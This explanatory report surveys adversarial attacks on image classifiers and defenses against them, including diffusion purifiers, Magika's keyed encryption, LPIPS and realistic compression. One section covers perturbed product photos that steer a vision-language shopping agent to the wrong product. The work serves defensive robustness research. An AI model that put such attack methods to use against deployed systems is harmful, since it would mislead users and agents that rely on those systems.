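| None | 94.8% | 26.6% / 0.9% | 76.5% | 37.6% / 5.2% |
| Random noise | 77.1% | 64.1% / 60.5% | 64.7% | 62.3% / 60.1% |
| Adversarial training | 85.5% | 77.5% / 67.3% | 57.5% | 52.9% / 46.8% |
| PuriDefense | 84.1% | 77.3% / 67.8% | 66.7% | 65.0% / 59.1% |
| PuriDefense with adversarial training | 84.6% | 81.5% / 78.7% | 57.8% | 55.4% / 53.2% |

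On CIFAR-10, PuriDefense matched an adversarially trained classifier, and combining the two added about 11 points after 2,500 queries. On ImageNet, simple noise did slightly better than PuriDefense under this attack. PuriDefense's clean accuracy was about 10 points lower than the standard model's on both datasets, although Guo, Li and colleagues describe it as comparable.

The attacker in these tests did not average repeated queries, and its 2,500 readings were a small fraction of the 100,000 that Ali and colleagues allowed. This matters because the designers prove that a query attack moves towards an image that works against the average of the purifiers, and they acknowledge that such images still exist. More purifiers make the readings noisier, so the search takes longer. A test that averaged 10 and then 50 readings per step would show how much longer.

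### A secret key in the input

The defender can also use a secret that attackers can't easily guess. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* tests this idea on Magika, Google's neural network for identifying file types, which Gmail uses to send each attachment to the right malware scanner.

Before classification, the defense encrypts the 1,536 bytes that Magika examines. It uses AES, a standard encryption method, to encrypt each 16-byte block with a secret key. The defended classifier is trained on encrypted input, so it can still learn the patterns that distinguish file types.

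Full AES uses at least ten rounds of scrambling, but this defense uses only one because accuracy falls sharply with more. In a standard AES round, a change to one input byte affects four output bytes, and after two rounds it affects all 16. This spreading makes an attack harder to transfer but also hides the patterns the classifier needs.

Before the defense, an attacker could fool Magika 90% of the time by changing 13 bytes. With the defense, an attacker who trained 512 substitute models with other keys needed to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. The first attacker also had the model's exact weights, so the key accounts for only part of the difference. A better comparison is with another defense in the study, which secretly changed which bytes the model examined. It also made transfer harder at first, but an attacker with enough substitutes could restore a success rate above 90%.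 The keyed version adds less than a microsecond per file, and Google has deployed it in Gmail.

The key protects only against attackers who don't have it. Someone with the key and the weights could still run a white-box attack, and a large enough query search could also succeed. Replacing a leaked key requires retraining the classifier. The researchers are also unsure whether the method would work for harder tasks. File types have very distinctive byte patterns, but scrambling a photograph might destroy much more of the information a classifier needs.

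### When black-box robustness counts

A black-box test is most relevant to a service that keeps its weights and keys private and limits how many queries each account can send. If the limit is 1,000 queries a day, an attack that needs 100,000 takes 100 days from one account. An attacker with 100 accounts could finish it in one day, so the service also has to detect coordinated accounts.

Some services compare each query with earlier ones and block any that look too similar. Ali and colleagues note that attackers have found ways around several such systems. Qin and colleagues point out that an attacker can also spread similar queries over a long period, which forces the service to store and search a long history of queries.

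Black-box figures are misleading when the attacker can obtain a copy of the model. At the time of the Magika study, Gmail used the same weights as the public release, so an attacker could prepare a white-box attack offline even though the service revealed very little. Hiding the preprocessing is also weak protection. Ali and colleagues describe earlier work in which attackers identified an unknown resize, crop or rounding step from a system's outputs and then included it in the attack.

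A diffusion purifier's accuracy under attack can depend heavily on whether the attacker has access to the model. In *Purify++*, DiffPure kept 85.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under Square Attack. The purifier proposed in that paper kept 91.2% under Square Attack and 90.5% under SPSA with 1,280 queries. Kassis and colleagues used white-box gradients to reduce DiffPure's accuracy to 48.0%, with each image purified once. If Square Attack used the same perturbation budget of 8/255, the gap between DiffPure's black-box and white-box accuracy is about 37 points. A company that uses a published purifier and classifier should plan for the lower figure, because an attacker can download both.

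## Perturbations that people can see

A defense that can't stop an attack may still force the attacker to make larger changes. Feature squeezing, for instance, raised the distortion He and colleagues needed on CIFAR-10 by a factor of 2.8. If the changes become visible, a person who looks at the image can reject it. But many systems act on images that nobody checks, so a visible attack works just as well against them.

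*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) uses photographs of 200 bird species to measure how much a defense raises the perturbation budget an attack needs, and how often people notice the perturbations. AutoAttack reduced an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy from 73.7% to 0.15% with a budget of only 1/255. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 had 44.0% accuracy at 1/255 and 5.6% at 8/255, but its accuracy on clean images was 20 points lower than the ordinary model's.

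In a survey, 330 people each labelled 50 such photographs as clean or perturbed. They saw ten photographs, each in a clean version and four perturbed versions with budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. They spotted over 80% of the perturbations at 8/255 and more than half at 4/255, but did poorly at smaller budgets. To fool the adversarially trained classifier almost every time, an attacker would therefore need a perturbation that most of these people noticed.

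The survey made detection fairly easy because participants had seen examples and could compare versions of the same photograph. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports much lower detection of M-Attack-V2, an attack on models that process both images and text. Its participants also knew they were looking for perturbations, but they flagged only 27.4% of the attacked images at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255.

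The visibility of a perturbation can also depend on the attack, even when the budget is the same. In another test, ten participants each saw 40 attacked images from four attacks, all at 16/255, and picked the 20 that looked most perturbed. They chose 84% of the AnyAttack images but only about 30% of the M-Attack-V2 images.

### Perceptual distances

Norms are a poor guide to visibility because they don't depend on how changes are arranged. Brightening every colour value by 8 levels gives the same ℓ∞ and ℓ2 distances as randomly raising or lowering each value by 8 levels, but the random change looks like grain. Moving a sharp edge by one pixel can change some values by almost their full range, yet few people would notice.

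A *perceptual distance* is meant to measure how different two images look to people. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, use LPIPS, the distance that Kassis and colleagues used to limit their low-frequency attack. It compares what happens inside an image network when it processes the two pictures:

1. Record the output of every layer. At each position in the image, a layer produces a list of numbers, one for each feature it detects.
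2. Rescale each list to have length 1.
3. Divide the numbers from layer l by √(w_l · h_l), where w_l and h_l are the layer's width and height, so that large layers don't dominate.
4. Join all the numbers into one long list φ(x) and calculate

LPIPS(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂

The original version of LPIPS weights its features according to human judgements, but Laidlaw and colleagues left the weights out. They asked online workers how visible seven kinds of perturbation were, and found that LPIPS correlated well with the answers.

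They also trained a classifier on attacks limited by LPIPS and tested it on 100 ImageNet classes against five other attacks, including ones that shift colours or bend shapes. An image counted as correct only if the classifier withstood all five. The classifier scored 32.5%, compared with 12.3% after training on ℓ2 attacks and 0.5% after training on ℓ∞ attacks, so training with a perceptual limit protected against a wider range of changes. That limit still excludes attacks such as a conspicuous sticker, which anyone can see but which doesn't change what the object is.

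LPIPS relies on a neural network, so attackers can fool it too, as *R-LPIPS* (2023) demonstrates. *LipSim* (2023) describes tiny perturbations that made DreamSim, another perceptual distance, give large values for images that look identical. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that a small perturbation can completely defeat an unsafe-image filter that uses such a distance.

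An attacker working within an LPIPS limit would benefit from the opposite error, where a large visible change gets a small LPIPS distance. LPIPS may match human judgements of ordinary perturbations and still be wrong about those an attacker has optimised against it.

*RAID* (2025) is a set of attacked images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures. Its average LPIPS is 0.09 at 8/255, 0.24 at 16/255 and 0.40 at 32/255. *RAID* doesn't call even the smallest perturbations imperceptible, because a low LPIPS only means that the measured distortion is low. Kassis and colleagues allowed an LPIPS of up to 0.05, which is below *RAID*'s average at 8/255, so their limit may not have been as loose as it seems. The comparison is rough, though, because LPIPS also depends on the images and the network.

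### When people agree with the attack

Tests of robust accuracy assume that people would still give an attacked image its original label. If a perturbation makes a cat look like a dog, a classifier that labels the image "dog" has not clearly made a mistake.

Fort found signs of this when attacking the multi-resolution ensemble at 8/255. In a November 2024 lecture at EPFL, a Swiss university, Fort showed the audience two attacked images and a short list of classes. The ensemble had labelled a house "road" and a sea "mountain", and most of the audience chose the same wrong labels.

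Two images are enough to show that an 8/255 perturbation can mislead people, but not how often it does. The short list may also have biased the audience towards the wrong answers. Fort gives no vote counts and no results for the original images, which might also have confused some people.

The ensemble's designers also presented interpretable perturbations as a sign of robustness. When they started from a blank image and ran an attack towards "cat" with no budget limit, cat-like features appeared. Zhang and colleagues call this perhaps the most convincing evidence for the defense, because it suggested that the gradients were useful and that the network relied on the same features as people. Robust models often produce interpretable perturbations, but a model can produce them without being robust.

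Zhang and colleagues found some perturbations that made sense to a human viewer, such as one that turned a cat into a dog, and others that did not. Their attack reduced the ensemble's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 10.9%. An earlier defense, ME-Net, had also produced interpretable perturbations and turned out to have little robustness.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier kept 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, 3 percentage points more than the 2023 classifier in ADBM's comparison. It misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under attack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then labelled the attacked versions of these misclassified images.

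An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four human raters gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. For 39% of these, the classifier and most of the raters chose the same wrong class. The other invalid images no longer showed any object clearly.

If people labelled all the remaining 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.5%. Bartoldson and colleagues treat this as an estimate of the human limit. Excluding the 727 invalid images raises the classifier's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

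The attack did not cause all the human errors. On the 2,629 attacked images, people were right about 64% of the time, which was 25% lower than on the clean versions, so they must have misread more than a tenth of the clean versions. The sample was also small, with three raters from one research team, and none of the attacks targeted the raters.

Earlier research that Bartoldson and colleagues cite found that attacks on robust classifiers fool people more easily than attacks on ordinary ones. The share of invalid images, 7% of the whole test set, may therefore differ for a preprocessing defense. If the same 7% did apply to the multi-resolution ensemble, excluding those images would raise its accuracy only from 10.9% to about 11.8%. Human confusion can explain some of the errors at 8/255, but not a drop of 50 points.

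### An agent that shops

Lin and colleagues, who studied the shopping agent in November 2026, give an example of a visible attack that no one is there to notice. A seller uploads a product photo, and the agent reads the page and chooses without the buyer seeing the photo.

The agent used Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that processes images and text. Each shop page was 960 × 540 pixels and showed five products with photos 176 pixels wide. The agent had to pick the product named in the request, and the attacker altered the photo of one wrong product. The perturbation budget was 64/255 on shop pages and 8/255 in a separate test where the model answered questions about text in photographs.

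A perturbation budget of 64/255 is enough to blend any other picture into a photo at 25% opacity, so a perturbation could change what the product looks like. To check this, two annotators classified 200 perturbed photos and 100 clean ones. They were at least as accurate on the perturbed photos as on the clean ones, and they agreed closely with each other. The products remained recognisable, so the agent's wrong choices were real errors.

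Lin and colleagues compared defenses at similar losses of clean accuracy, because a defense can look robust just because it sacrifices more clean accuracy. Stronger compression, for example, usually removes more of a perturbation but also more of the picture. For each simple transformation, they chose the setting that lost the most clean accuracy without losing more than the purifier did.

The main purifier was a four-step version of Divide-and-Conquer. It adds noise up to t = 0.4 in the 15% of the page that the model attends to most, and up to 0.2 elsewhere. It lowered performance on clean inputs by 3.0 points. The settings that matched this drop were JPEG at quality 60, rounding to 3 bits, and noise with a standard deviation of 8 colour levels.

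A grey-box attacker prepared eight perturbations per page, and the test used the one that worked best against each defense. Without a defense, the agent chose the attacker's product on 43 of 60 pages. Accuracy was 87.5% with the purifier, 40.0% with JPEG, 36.7% with rounding and 30.0% with noise.

The matching was imprecise because each loss of clean accuracy was estimated from only 200 pages. JPEG at quality 90 appeared to lose more clean accuracy than JPEG at quality 60. But no setting of the simple transformations kept more than 68.3%, so the purifier's lead does not depend on exact matching. On 273 further pages, the purifier kept 83.2% (95% interval 78.8–87.4), compared with 44.0% (38.1–49.8) for the best matched transformation.

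### When the attacker learns the agent's defense

The table gives accuracy on shop pages at a perturbation size of 64/255, before and after the attacker learns the defense, with 95% intervals in brackets. The drops in accuracy on clean pages are estimated from 200 pages.

| Defense | Clean cost, points | Attacker unaware of defense | Attacker knows defense | Attacked pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
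| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0% (28.3–51.7) | 8.3% (1.7–16.7) | 60 |
| Noise, 16 levels | 3.4 | 39.6% (28.3–51.3) | 12.1% (5.0–20.0) | 60 |
| Four-step purifier | 3.0 | 87.5% (79.2–94.2) | 57.5% (45.0–70.0) | 60 |
| Four-step purifier, stronger setting | 5.3 | 89.2% (81.7–95.8) | 80.8% (70.8–90.0) | 60 |
| Purifier with t = 0.2 everywhere | 4.0 | 85.0% (75.0–93.3) | 50.8% (38.3–63.3) | 60 |
| SSNI | 2.5 | 45.0% (25.0–65.0) | 30.0% (10.0–50.0) | 20 |
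| DiffCAP | 1.0 | 25.0% (10.0–45.0) | 10.0% (0.0–25.0) | 20 |

The four-step purifier lost 30.0 points when the attacker knew about it, almost as many as JPEG, which lost 31.7, so its advantage over JPEG comes from starting much higher. The stronger setting, which raises the noise outside the attended region from 0.2 to 0.3, lost only 8.4 points.

The figures in the "attacker knows defense" column are upper bounds on robust accuracy, and the attack that produced them was fairly short. It ran for 60 steps with two random draws per step, compared with the 200 steps and 20 draws that Lee and Kim used on image classifiers. The intervals account for chance differences between pages but not for a weak attack.

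Lin and colleagues tested a longer attack on 20 pages, continuing to 180 steps and adding a restart. Accuracy fell from 97.5% to 95.0% for the four-step purifier and from 95.0% to 80.0% for the purifier with t = 0.2 everywhere, so the shorter attack on the second purifier had clearly not converged.

Both starting figures are far above those in the table, which suggests that the check left out the strongest perturbation for each page. It also omitted the stronger setting, so the 80.8% result should be tested with a longer attack before anyone relies on it.

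The range of settings an attacker prepares for also matters. In the test with text in photographs, accuracy with JPEG at quality 20 was 66.9% against perturbations optimised for qualities from 60 to 95. It fell to 57.1% when Lin and colleagues added a perturbation optimised for qualities from 10 to 95. They also cite an earlier attack on Qwen3-VL whose success rate against JPEG rose from 21.6% to 53.3% once the attacker optimised through the compression.

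### Why estimating the noise failed

SSNI adds more noise to images with a large score. On the attacked shop pages, its noise level averaged t = 0.048, which is about 21 colour levels with the usual noise schedule, while the perturbation could be as large as 64.

A smooth perturbation barely changes the score. When Lin and colleagues replaced the clean photo with a smoothly perturbed one, SSNI's noise level rose only from 0.0785 to 0.0793 on the parts of the page covering the photo. Using t = 0.175 (about 79 colour levels) everywhere reduced clean accuracy by the same amount as SSNI, but kept 75.0% accuracy against the grey-box attacker, compared with SSNI's 56.7%. On 273 further pages, the uniform setting's advantage over SSNI was 17.9 points (12.8–23.4).

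Estimating where to add noise helped little. Removing the attention mask lowered the four-step purifier's accuracy from 87.5% to 84.2%, but this 3.3-point difference could be due to chance (−1.7 to 9.2). DiffCAP, a purifier for models that process images and text, uses the model's representation of the image to decide when to stop adding noise. Across five versions of this rule, accuracy was between 28.3% and 35.0%, little better than with no defense.

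A well-chosen fixed noise level therefore worked at least as well as these estimates. The result held on a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where the four-step purifier kept 78.3% with or without its mask, while SSNI kept 30.0%.

### Why resizing ruined text

The resize to 256 × 256 pixels, which caused the 35.7-point loss on text described earlier, removes much of the detail in small letters. In a photograph 1,024 pixels wide, a letter 16 pixels wide shrinks to 4, and the purifier then adds noise to what remains. On the shop pages, each product photo shrinks from 176 × 176 pixels to about 47 × 83, and the loss on clean pages was 16.5 points. The loss on text was larger in later tests, at 41.5 points (38.3–44.6) on 1,000 new questions and 58.8 points on Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

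Tiling avoids most of this loss, but the purifier still has to process the text. Lin and colleagues found that perturbing only the letters fooled the model on 25 of 50 photographs, whereas perturbing an equal area elsewhere worked on about 5% of 21 photographs. Purifying only the tiles with text reduced performance on clean photographs about as much as purifying every tile. A defender therefore can't avoid this reduction by leaving the text unpurified, because the attack works best there.

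### Realistic reconstructions

A purifier's output can look natural even when its input doesn't. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, studied this with learned image compression, in which one neural network reduces an image to a compact code and another rebuilds it. Training minimises

code size + λ · distortion − β · realism

Distortion is the difference between the rebuilt image and the original. Realism measures how closely rebuilt images as a group resemble natural photographs, so a larger β makes the network more likely to generate convincing detail that was not in the original. For example, if compression discards the exact texture of leaves, a realistic model generates new leaf texture.

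One model, CRDR, lets the user adjust the level of realism. Räber and colleagues put it in front of a ResNet-50 and attacked the two together on 5,000 ImageNet images. Clean accuracy was 46.1% with low realism and 62.0% with high realism.

| PGD steps | 4/255, low realism | 4/255, high realism | 8/255, low realism | 8/255, high realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.2% | 36.1% | 8.6% | 24.4% |
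| 50 | 9.4% | 23.3% | 3.1% | 10.9% |
| 400 | 7.7% | 19.2% | 1.5% | 6.5% |

High realism helped at every attack length, but longer attacks removed much of the apparent robustness. The main comparison of defenses used only 10 PGD steps, so it overstates how well the high-realism version works. After 400 steps at 4/255, that version's accuracy is 19.2%. It still correctly classifies 31% of the images it got right before the attack, compared with 17% for the low-realism version, so higher clean accuracy alone doesn't explain its advantage.

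Räber and colleagues conclude that this robustness does not come from gradient masking. For comparison, they show severe masking in Hyperprior, another compression model. Hyperprior kept about 79% accuracy under 400 steps of PGD, and nearly the same accuracy when they replaced its gradients with random numbers. But an attack that instead used gradients from a network trained to imitate Hyperprior reduced accuracy to 1.0% at 4/255.

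CRDR did not behave this way. Its own gradients produced the strongest attacks at 4/255, and its accuracy fell almost to zero at larger budgets. But its loss surface was about six times as uneven as the bare classifier's at both levels of realism, and at 16/255, gradients from an imitation network produced stronger attacks than its own. CRDR therefore masks gradients to some degree, although greater realism does not seem to make this worse.

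Räber and colleagues suggest that realistic images help because the classifier was trained on natural photographs and handles compression artefacts badly. Training the classifier on low-realism reconstructions would test this explanation. If robust accuracy on these then matched that on realistic reconstructions, the advantage of realism would come from the images' similarity to the classifier's training data.

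Räber and colleagues put CRDR, a high-realism compression method, in front of 11 leading ImageNet classifiers from RobustBench that were already robust, and each lost between 5 and 8 points of robust accuracy at 8/255. They did not test compression with diffusion models, which produces the most realistic images but takes far more computation to attack.

Realistic reconstruction can also make human review less useful. When Räber and colleagues attacked the high-realism version, the perturbation mainly followed the edges of objects and changed the texture the model generated, but the rebuilt images still looked realistic. A reviewer who sees only the purified image might therefore notice nothing wrong, so a system that relies on people to catch visible attacks should show them the original upload.
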